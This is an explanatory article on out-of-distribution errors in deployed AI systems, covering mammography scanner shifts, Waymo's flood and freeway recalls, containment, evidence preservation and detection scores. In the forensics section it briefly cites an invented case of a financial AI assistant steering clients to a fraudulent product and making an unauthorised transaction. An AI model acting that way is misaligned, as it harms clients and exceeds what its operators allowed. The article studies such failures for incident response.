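# Responding to a serious AI error on out-of-distribution data: incident review, disclosure and the decision to pause

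## What an out-of-distribution error is, and who has to act on it

An out-of-distribution error is a wrong output from a machine-learning system on an input unlike its training data. A driving system trained on few examples of flooded roads may drive into one. A program that reads breast X-rays may miss a tumour because the image came from a type of machine absent from its training data. Such errors matter most in systems already in use, where an output can control a car or affect a diagnosis. When one occurs, somebody has to decide whether to restrict the system or switch it off, whom to tell, how to repair it and when to return it to use.

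### How a model learns, and where testing is thin

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set these values using examples rather than writing rules by hand. The examples are often pairs of an input and the right answer, such as an X-ray and the later biopsy result. Developers run the inputs through the function, measure how far the outputs are from the answers, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. This training constrains the function closely where examples are plentiful, because bad answers there would have shown up as errors. Where examples are scarce, many different functions fit the data about equally well, and training ends on one of them for reasons that have little to do with whether its answers are right.

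The function still returns an answer for inputs outside its training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one or the other.

Testing often leaves the same gap, because developers commonly test on examples set aside from the collection they trained on, so whatever is scarce in training is scarce in testing too. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, this kind of test almost always overstates real-world performance. The guide also describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on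 18% of all hospitalisations. Its score for distinguishing patients with sepsis from the rest was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Training distribution and operating scope

A model's training distribution is the range of situations in its training data and how often each one occurs. Frequency matters as much as range, because a model trained on a million daytime pictures and a dozen night-time ones learns very little about the night. An out-of-distribution input is one that appears rarely or never in the training distribution.

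"Rarely" has no agreed cut-off, and people use "out-of-distribution" loosely in other ways too. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal separate four meanings of the term and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on unfamiliar data in general. The ambiguity also causes trouble after an accident, because the term could refer to a new camera, a new kind of object or an odd combination of ordinary things, which call for different repairs.

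A system's operating scope is the written set of conditions in which people have approved it to run, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In driving this is called the operational design domain, a term the European aviation safety agency EASA has adopted for AI components. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out that any such scope only approximates the real conditions. Part of the difficulty is that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because nobody can fully specify the task, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. An engineer can state the speed and weather for an aircraft's approach but cannot list every picture of a runway that its camera might take. Defining the scope is harder still for general-purpose models, and *Toward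 Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that it would need a new vocabulary, because the existing one describes roads and weather.

A model's operating scope may not match its training distribution. Dario and colleagues also distinguish the set of inputs on which the model is accurate enough, and note that a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. If a model errs on an input inside its scope but outside its training distribution, the organisation had approved the model for conditions it had not learned. If the input was also outside the scope, someone ran the system where it should not have been running. If the input was familiar, "out-of-distribution" is the wrong explanation. Telling these cases apart takes evidence, and the methods for detecting unusual inputs have limits.

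### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Statisticians classify shifts by what happens to the relation between the input $x$ and the right answer $y$. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) applies three categories to clinical AI, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the corresponding formulas. In the table, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given input $x$.

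| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, $p(x)$ | The right answer for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$ | A model learned from photographs of cats and dogs and now meets cartoons of them. |
| Label shift | The frequency of outcomes, $p(y)$ | What each outcome looks like, $p(x \mid y)$ | Winter comes and far more patients have pneumonia. |
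| Concept shift, or concept drift | The relation between input and right answer, $p(y \mid x)$ | The inputs, $p(x)$ | A new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension. |

The cartoons come from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

A shift is a change across a whole stream of cases, whereas an out-of-distribution input is a single case, and either can occur without the other. In the hypertension example, every blood-pressure reading looks familiar, but the model is still wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any model that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind.

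It can be hard to tell which shift has occurred, or whether one has. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the changed mix of patients may have worsened the model's performance, but adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources.

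New equipment is the best-documented source of covariate shift in medicine. A mammography machine processes its images before anyone sees them, and may reduce noise, sharpen edges and adapt contrast to suit the human eye. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* explains that AI companies mostly design their products for these processed images, so a change in processing changes what the model receives. The model gives each image a score, and a threshold determines whether the image is flagged. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) showed that a new scanner can shift all the scores, making the old threshold no longer suitable, even though the model still ranks cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before. On one unfamiliar scanner, their model scored 0.295 on Youden's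 index (the share of cancers caught plus the share of healthy cases cleared, minus one). Realigning the scores without retraining the model raised the index to 0.651.

Adjusting a program's threshold for a different machine does not always fix its errors. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three types of machine. With a single threshold, it caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines and on GE machines, but 65.7% on the Philips machine. Of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found through screening, the program failed to flag 16. Twelve of those were on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of all the images. A separate threshold for Philips raised the share caught there to 77.1%. An executive of the program's maker told the researchers that the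 training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. That fits the result, though the company has published no details of the training data. The Philips figures rest on just 35 cancers, and they come from a simulation in which the program decided alone, which would be neither ethical nor legal in real screening.

The error can also produce too many alarms. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found that Google's mammography model would have called back 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older machine from the same maker. Excess call-backs show up in the workload, but missed cancers may not come to light for months or years, which is why *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes models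 as failing "silently" when image acquisition changes.

### Consequential errors and near misses

A consequential error here means a wrong output that caused serious harm, or would have done so but for luck. Official definitions differ on whether to include these near misses, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm. The European Union's AI Act limits the term "serious incident" to cases where harm has occurred, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

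The argument for counting near misses is that the fault is the same whether or not anyone is hurt. On 20 April 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, encountered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that on faster roads its cars may detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. The taxi was empty, but the same software would have been driving if it had carried passengers, and Waymo recalled the fleet. In November 2026 it issued another recall because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes, although it knew of no collision or injury from those events, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

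Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Even if an organisation notices a near miss with an AI system, other organisations may therefore not learn of it.

### Why one failure bears on every copy

Copies of a model run on the same parameters, so a weakness in one is a weakness in all of them, whereas one human driver's mistake on a flooded road reveals little about other drivers. After the single flood incident, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) gives the estimated share with the defect as 100%. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

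Copies of the same model run under different conditions. A car that never encounters standing water will never show a fault that standing water triggers, and a hospital that sets its own threshold may get different decisions from the same scores. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they may fail on a question once and answer it correctly the next time. One failure is therefore good evidence that every copy has the weakness, but it is a poor guide to how often the weakness will do damage, which has to be estimated separately.

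Copies of a general-purpose model run inside other companies' products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a fault in such a model can spread to every application that depends on it, across several sectors at once. Switching to a competitor's model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

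### Who has to act, and in what order

The developer builds the model, holds the training data and can change the parameters. The deploying organisation uses the model, knows the local conditions and can usually stop using it. The AI Act calls them "provider" and "deployer" (defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page) and gives each different duties. The people affected by the system include patients, passengers, and bystanders who never agreed to its use. Article 3 defines 68 terms but does not define "affected person". The regulator receives reports and in some fields can restrict a system directly, as California did in November when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

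Waymo both develops and deploys its software and owns its whole fleet, so it could change every car at once. A hospital that buys AI software is in a weaker position, because it may not know what the training data contained, and the developer may not know that the hospital has bought a new scanner. The scanner's manufacturer can also alter the images with a software update, which Roschewitz and colleagues note is largely outside the AI developer's control.

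The decisions come in a rough order but overlap considerably. The deploying organisation first limits further harm and preserves the evidence. It then works out, usually with the developer's help, whether the input really lay outside the training distribution, and reviews the causes, including those unrelated to the model. It has to decide whether the system may keep running, in whole or in part, long before that review ends. Reporting deadlines may also fall before then, and the organisation owes the people affected an explanation. It then repairs the system and, once it has evidence that the repair worked, decides whether to return it to service. In the flood case, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps on the day of the incident, began the recall four days later and filed its report on 6 May. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged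 the recall.

### An invented example: the new scanner

In this invented case, a hospital network uses a model bought from an outside developer to read 2,000 scans a day. The network installs a new scanner, which supplies 100 of those daily scans. After reading 3,000 scans from the new scanner, the model misses one serious condition.

Nobody yet knows whether the scanner contributed to the error. The network's overall accuracy figures may not help much, because an average over all scans can hide a decline in a small part of them. The scanner is still in use, and the model is still analyzing its images.

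## The first hours: limiting further harm and preserving the evidence

The hospital network in the invented example can act before it knows why its model missed the condition. On its security blog, Microsoft advises teams that handle AI incidents to stop the continuing harm first and investigate in parallel. But a change that stops the errors may also erase the system that made them, so somebody has to save a copy first.

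### Ways to contain the harm

Containment measures range from blocking one type of input to switching the system off. A narrow measure keeps more of the service running, but it works only if the organisation has guessed correctly what went wrong.

Blocking the type of input that caused the error is the narrowest measure, and it usually causes little disruption because only the people who send those inputs lose the service. It can take effect within minutes if software can recognise the input, and Microsoft aims to use such measures to reduce active harm within the first hour. The hospital could do this easily, because a medical image file normally records which machine made it. A question to a language model is harder to block, since a user can reword it. Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs a necessary stopgap that fails in the long run because attackers adapt. Even without an attacker,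 a block stops only the inputs that its author thought of.

An organisation can also narrow the operating scope, for instance by keeping cars off fast roads in heavy rain. This covers situations that nobody has individually described. A company that controls its whole fleet can do it within a day. However, the same weakness can still cause errors within the new limits, and the organisation gives up many uses that would have gone well.

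Sending cases to a person keeps the service going, as long as enough qualified people are available. In the hospital, radiologists would take over the new scanner's 100 scans a day, or 5% of the total. If the scanner is not the cause, the model could still make the same error on the other 1,900. Radiologists should receive every scan from the new machine, because a model that passes on only the scans it scores as uncertain will keep those it gets wrong with high confidence scores.

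Returning to an earlier version takes minutes or hours if the organisation has kept one ready to run. This works well when a recent update introduced the fault. But an older version trained on much the same data probably has the same gap, and it also lacks any fixes made in the newer one. Waymo's flood recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system, so going back a generation would not have removed the weakness.

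Stopping the system ends its errors, but everyone who relied on it then has to use the fallback. A stop order can take effect quickly, although a moving car still has to find a safe place to stop. The hospital's radiologists would have to read all 2,000 scans a day, and if they could not keep up, the delays might harm patients too.

Developers of general-purpose models have further options, which *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) grades by severity. A developer can bar particular users, limit how many requests people send, remove features such as access to other software, or forbid high-stakes uses. The most drastic options are to withdraw the model or destroy it. All of these assume that the developer controls access. Once it has published the model's parameters, anyone with a copy can keep running the model.

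O'Brien and colleagues cite two early shutdowns. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it generated false information. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a widely used model could lead to deaths in some industries, and they want developers to arrange fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance.

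None of these measures helps people already affected by the system's errors. The hospital's model has read 3,000 scans from the new machine and may have missed something in more than one of them. The network needs a list of those patients on the first day, so that radiologists can start re-reading the scans if the machine becomes a suspected cause of the error.

### Who has the authority to act

The first person to notice an error may be a radiologist on a night shift or an operator watching a screen. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write down in advance what would trigger each restriction, who may impose it, and who decides if senior managers are unavailable. Without such a plan, people lose time working out who is in charge. They are also tempted to wait, because a restriction causes an immediate, visible loss of service, while the harm may not happen again. Customers should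 already have agreed in their contracts that the developer may restrict what they bought.

A developer can give many people the authority to restrict a model. Toyota let every worker on its production line halt the line by pulling the Andon cord, and Amazon lets customer-support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in this way. The drawback is false alarms, which do little harm when the restriction is narrow and easy to undo. For example, the radiologist on duty should be able to have one scanner's images diverted for a night without asking the developer. Shutting down a model that emergency services rely on calls for someone more senior, who has to be reachable at any hour.

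Microsoft wants one person, not necessarily the leading technical expert, to command the response, and wants staff to feel safe raising an alarm even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Some errors leave no time for people to respond. If a model starts to output instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, only an automatic filter can act before the user has read them.

Waymo separates the power to restrict its cars from the slower decision to recall them. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven of its cars entered freeway lanes with active construction on 18 May 2026. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the next day. Its Safety Board reviewed the matter on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall on 8 June. If the restriction had waited for the Board's decision, the cars could have stayed on freeways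 for almost three more weeks.

### The evidence to secure

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), Dehghantanha and Homayoun borrow a rule from computer forensics and propose collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. They also list the evidence that an AI system leaves behind. The table builds on their list and adds evidence of what people did.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How it gets lost |
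|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, with its parameters | Whether later tests run on the system that failed | An update overwrites it, or the developer retires it. |
| Raw input | Whether the input was unusual, and whether the error recurs | The system keeps only a processed or compressed copy. |
| Surrounding context, such as earlier messages, the operator's instructions and retrieved documents | What the model actually received | The software assembles it for one request and then discards it. |
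| Settings, such as thresholds and filters | Whether a setting contributed to the harmful decision | Someone changes them during containment. |
| Tool calls, meaning the model's requests to other software | What the system did as well as what it wrote | Nobody was recording them at the time. |
| Logs | The order of events, and whether other cases failed in the same way | Automatic deletion removes them, or logging was off. |
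| Human actions | Whether anyone saw, overrode or overlooked the output | Memories fade, and people hear each other's accounts. |

The evidence that disappears first is in the working memory of the chips that run the model, where one request may overwrite another. Investigators can rarely recover it unless someone set up a recording beforehand. Logs last longer, but Microsoft points out that AI products often log little and keep logs only briefly to protect users' privacy. An organisation has to decide before an incident how to reconcile privacy with the needs of an investigation, because missing records cannot be recreated afterwards.

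For the hospital, the raw input includes the image the model received and the scanner's original data, if the scanner stores them. The record should also include the scanner's software version, since a manufacturer's update may have changed the images. Whoever saves these files should note the time and everyone who handles them afterwards. They should also compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

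### Why the error may not happen again

Updating a model too quickly can make an error impossible to reproduce. Suppose the developer retrains the hospital's model overnight, overwrites the old parameters and finds in the morning that the new version reads the missed scan correctly. Nobody can now test whether the old version also failed on scans from other machines, or whether the threshold was at fault. The developer can avoid this problem by storing the old version where it can run but cannot affect patients. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

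Customers who use a model over the internet may have no copy of it to preserve. The company that runs it can change or retire it without telling them, so a test a week later may examine a different model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun see a need for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. They note that the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but does not define this kind of attestation.

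With language models, the error may fail to recur even if nothing has changed, because of the random element in how they pick words. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word near the start can lead to a different answer. If a model makes a certain error in 2% of attempts at the same question, the chance that it makes no such error in $n$ independent attempts is

$$0.98^n.$$

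If the error appears in 2% of attempts, there is about a 36% chance that 50 attempts will all give good answers, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the fault had gone. A 95% chance of seeing the error at least once would require 149 attempts. Saving the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, may help to repeat the output. It may not be enough if the retrieved documents have changed or the service has sent the request to another model.

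### What an investigator can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish investigators by how much of the system they can access. Their invented case is a financial firm's AI assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

The developer has full ("white-box") access to the model's parameters, training data and development records. It can compare the parameters with those of a version known to be sound, and estimate which training examples influenced an output. In the invented case, it links the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that these methods are often approximate in large models, and that their results should be treated as indications of a cause rather than automatic proof.

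The financial firm has partial, or "grey-box", access, meaning it holds the logs, instructions, retrieved documents and records of tool calls, but not the model itself. It can still narrow down the causes. It finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence finding.

An outside regulator may start with "black-box" access, which covers only inputs, outputs and other external behaviour. It can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic by testing a substitute model that imitates the original. But the regulator can have only low confidence in its conclusion, because it cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in the inputs and the developer has already updated the original by the time of the investigation.

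Whoever first sees the harm often lacks the evidence that would best explain it. The hospital can establish which image the model received and what score it gave, but only the developer can check whether the training data contained images from that type of scanner. The hospital should therefore ask the developer on the first day to preserve the model and the relevant records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their procedure as a first scaffold, which nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations.

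### Waymo's flooded roads

Waymo's flood case is a test of containment under favourable conditions, because the company had full access to its own system and could restrict every car at once. On 20 April 2026, floodwater swept one of its empty cars into Salado Creek in San Antonio. Clayton (2026) reports in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* that another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city about two weeks earlier. The chronology in Waymo's recall filing begins with the 20 April incident.

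According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car detected the flood and slowed but drove on, so the failure came after detection. An extra alarm for unusual inputs would have done little unless it also changed what the car did next.

Waymo's same-day weather and map restrictions kept its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. The company also suspended service in San Antonio. Its Safety Board decided on 24 April to issue the recall. The public form is dated 6 May, but NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) gives the report date as 1 May. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that Waymo says it filed on 30 April.

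The restriction depended on predicting where a car might meet a flood. On 20 May a sudden storm hit Atlanta, and another empty Waymo became stuck on a flooded road. The company told reporters that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before its other internal triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The first restriction had therefore left cars exposed whenever water arrived before the warning. A burst water main could also flood a road on a dry day. Waymo did not answer when the Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to one (AJC, 2026).

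The weakness may also have been wider than the recall described. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was riding in a different Waymo that got stuck three times during the storm. It first pulled into a flooded church car park, which is not a higher-speed road. Then, by her account, it drove into a flooded street at normal speed. If she is right about the speed, the software may not have detected the water at all, which would be a different fault from the one in San Antonio. Waymo could check this in its logs. Finally, the car took the lane with more water under a bridge. Remote staff had to reverse it out of the car park and from under the bridge, but only after it had entered the water.

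Waymo then restricted service much more widely. By 21 May it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio remained closed to riders, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo said the Texas suspensions were a precaution against forecast storms, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Closing a whole city removes the need to predict which street will flood, but it also stops every journey there. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was right in the short term, but that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. Excessive caution on the road also causes problems. FOX 7 Austin reported that in early May a Waymo blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water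 on the road, while witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through easily.

Waymo's freeway restrictions followed a similar course that spring. After six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in April, the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. The seven cars in May drove between the cones marking off a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. This time the committee kept the restriction until Waymo could identify and address the root causes.

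## Establishing whether the input was outside the training distribution

"The input was out of distribution" is a testable claim about the cause of an error. It means that the training data held few or no inputs like the one the model failed on, and that the model failed for that reason. Evidence for the first part is easy to find, because almost any input is unusual in some respect and only the training examples themselves are unambiguously inside the training distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) note that even ordinary test images fall outside the span of the training images.

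Guérin and colleagues therefore look for the inputs a model gets wrong, whether or not they are familiar. When they progressively brightened a set of test photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No step marks the point where the pictures stop being familiar, and the model still got more than a third of the brightest ones right. They also simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every image from an unfamiliar dataset and accepted every image from the familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the model had no label for, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

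### From one failed input to a tested explanation

The investigator first replays the saved input on the saved version of the model, with the original settings. Ideally, the replay starts from the raw input, and the investigator compares the result of each processing stage with the logs. If the replay gives a different output, the cause may be random variation or something outside the model, and the investigator has to determine which before going further. If the error recurs, later tests can examine the actual fault.

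The investigator next searches the training data. Counting examples by recorded properties, such as the make of scanner, is quick and sometimes decisive, but records leave a lot out. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied skin photographs with ink marks, which the images' medical records do not mention. The investigator also finds and examines the training examples most similar to the failed input. If there are many close matches with correct labels, a shortage of similar training data is a weak explanation for the error. If the close matches have wrong labels, the model may have learned the error from them.

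The investigator then changes one feature of the input at a time until the error disappears. Anthony and colleagues did this with photographs containing colour charts, shifting a chart's average colour while keeping its texture and the rest of the picture the same. Such edits can show that a feature matters, which searching the training data cannot. However, an edited image may be unfamiliar in a new way. Some errors also depend on two features together, so if no single change removes the error, the investigator has to try changing pairs.

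Finally, the organisation measures the model's accuracy on similar cases. Suppose radiologists re-read the 3,000 scans from the hospital's new machine and find 30 patients with the serious condition. If the model catches 90% of such patients on the older machines, it should miss about three of the 30 even if the new scanner makes no difference, so the one known miss is not evidence that the model is less accurate on the new scanner. If the re-reading shows that the model missed nine, the result is harder to attribute to chance, because a model that still caught 90% would miss nine or more only about 1 time in 500. The radiologists should also re-read a sample from the older machines, since a second look may find extra misses there too.

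### Three scores for how unusual an input is

Researchers have developed many scores for how unfamiliar an input is to a model. Most use either the model's final probabilities or its features, the numbers it computes just before it produces an answer.

The maximum softmax probability is the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer:

$$\max_c \, p(y=c \mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible answers. A low value means that the model is unsure, and the method treats this as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

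The Mahalanobis distance uses the features $z$ of the input. Let $\mu_c$ be the average features of the training examples with answer $c$, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The squared distance to the nearest average is

$$\min_c \, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in a feature that normally varies little.

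The nearest-neighbour distance is simply how far the input lies from its $k$-th closest training example in feature space:

$$\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

For a small example, suppose that the hospital's model reduces each scan to two features. Healthy scans cluster around (0, 0) and diseased ones around (6, 0), and the two groups are equally common in the training data. In both groups the features follow independent bell curves, with a variance of 4 for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. The missed scan has the features (1, 2). Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the healthy average is

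$$\frac{1^2}{4} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16.25,$$

and from the diseased average it is 22.25, so the score is 16.25. For these bell curves the two distances also determine the probability of "healthy":

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(22.25-16.25)/2}} \approx 0.95.$$

The three closest training scans have the features (1, 0.5), (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.2), at distances of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8. With $k=3$ the nearest-neighbour score is 1.8.

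| Score | Missed scan | Range for about 95% of familiar scans | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.95 | 0.64 or more | Ordinary |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 16.25 | 6 or less | Very unusual |
| Distance to third neighbour | 1.8 | 0.6 or less (assumed) | Unusual |

The scores disagree because the scan is unusual only in its second feature, which isn't used to tell healthy from diseased. According to *CORE* (2026), no score based on the model's output can detect an unfamiliar input that produces a confident answer.

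Distance scores can also miss changes. In the example, moving a scan two units along the second feature adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, while the same move along the first adds 1. A change in a highly variable feature may therefore barely raise the score. Anthony and colleagues think this helps to explain why the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on skin photographs, where the lesions are reddish, was 31.5% higher for detecting red ink than black ink. (AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a more unusual score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) The nearest-neighbour distance has roughly the opposite problem. A theorem in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) shows that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ mainly in features that vary little, their nearest-neighbour distances can be almost the same.

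A score also has to come from the exact model version that failed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 scoring methods on 56 models with the same architecture but different training, and found that a model's accuracy did not reliably predict how well the methods worked on it.

### Why no score settles the question

Li and colleagues argue that changing the formula does not fix the underlying problem, because training a model only to sort familiar inputs into categories does not require it to learn what distinguishes those inputs from everything else. The model's features can show whether an input is atypical for that model, and its probabilities show whether the choice between known answers is close, but neither directly shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

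A low unusualness score does not prove that an input was inside the training distribution. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. They also tested 14 larger models using scores based on the models' outputs. A cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

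A high score also doesn't prove that the input was outside the training distribution, or that this caused the error. Many ordinary photographs show several objects, which may leave the model's choice of label uncertain. Li and colleagues found that output-based scores barely separated these familiar but ambiguous pictures from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. An input can also be unfamiliar without that causing an error, as with the brightened photographs that the classifier still labelled correctly. A misread scan with a distance of 16.25 might have been misread on any machine, because the tumour was tiny.

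Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples to estimate the best result that any score based on a model's features could achieve. Even for the largest model they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet, this best result fell more than 5% short of the maximum on a difficult comparison. Adding an "anything else" category to a model worked only when the outliers in training resembled those in later inputs.

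*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a single-author preprint, accepts this argument and warns that flawed benchmarks can distort tests of these scores. It reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on office documents, far worse than guessing. The benchmark had labelled memos as unfamiliar although the model had trained on memos, so it penalised the detector for correctly treating them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He calls his result complementary to that of Li and colleagues because the limit they describe, unlike a flawed benchmark, cannot be repaired. His clean tests showed a similar gap, with a classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples finding them far more reliably than any detector without them. In practice, if a developer has already added images from the new scanner to its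 reference data, a missed scan from that scanner will look familiar.

The criticism applies most strongly to a live detector, which has to flag kinds of input it has not been given before. After an incident, the investigator may be better placed. The hospital has 3,000 scans from the new machine, and the developer can train a classifier to distinguish them from the model's original training scans. If the classifier succeeds on scans held back from its own training, the two groups differ. The difference might still be trivial, such as a manufacturer's stamp in the corner of every image, so the investigator has to go back to changing one feature at a time. This method cannot be used when there is only one unusual input and no similar ones.

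### Shortcut learning

Some errors occur because a model relies on a feature that happened to accompany the correct answer in training. Suppose that most of the training X-rays of enlarged hearts also show a pacemaker. A model can then do well by recognising pacemakers, even when tested on other images from the same collection. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model may later miss an enlarged heart in a patient without a pacemaker, or report one in a patient who has a healthy heart and some other device. Anthony and colleagues excluded X-rays showing pacemakers and other support devices from their training data to avoid this kind of bias.

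Unusualness scores are poorly suited to finding shortcuts. Enlarged hearts and pacemakers are both familiar, and only the combination is rare. The model may also be very confident. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which objects associated with one answer pushed a model towards high-confidence predictions. The better test is to remove the pacemaker from the image, or add one, and see whether the answer changes.

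Calling such a case out of distribution is partly accurate, because the combination was scarce in training. But the label can lead the developer to collect more X-rays from the same hospitals, which would contain the same correlation between pacemakers and enlarged hearts. The developer instead needs X-rays that show one without the other.

### Ruling out other explanations

An unfamiliar input is only one possible cause of a wrong output, and the others need tests of their own.

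| Explanation | How to test it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Specialists who have not seen the model's output judge the case and its closest training examples | The "error" was correct, or similar training examples have wrong labels |
| Badly set decision rule | Look at the model's scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions | Sick patients still score above healthy ones, but below the threshold |
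| Software fault | Replay the raw input and inspect each processing stage | The model received something different from what the scanner or user sent |
| Human error | Compare the logged output with what people did before and after it | Someone entered the wrong image, or dismissed a correct warning |

More than one of these can be true at once, and a human error may have organisational causes, which are for the incident review to examine. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater before driving into it, so an unfamiliar view of the road would explain at most part of that failure.

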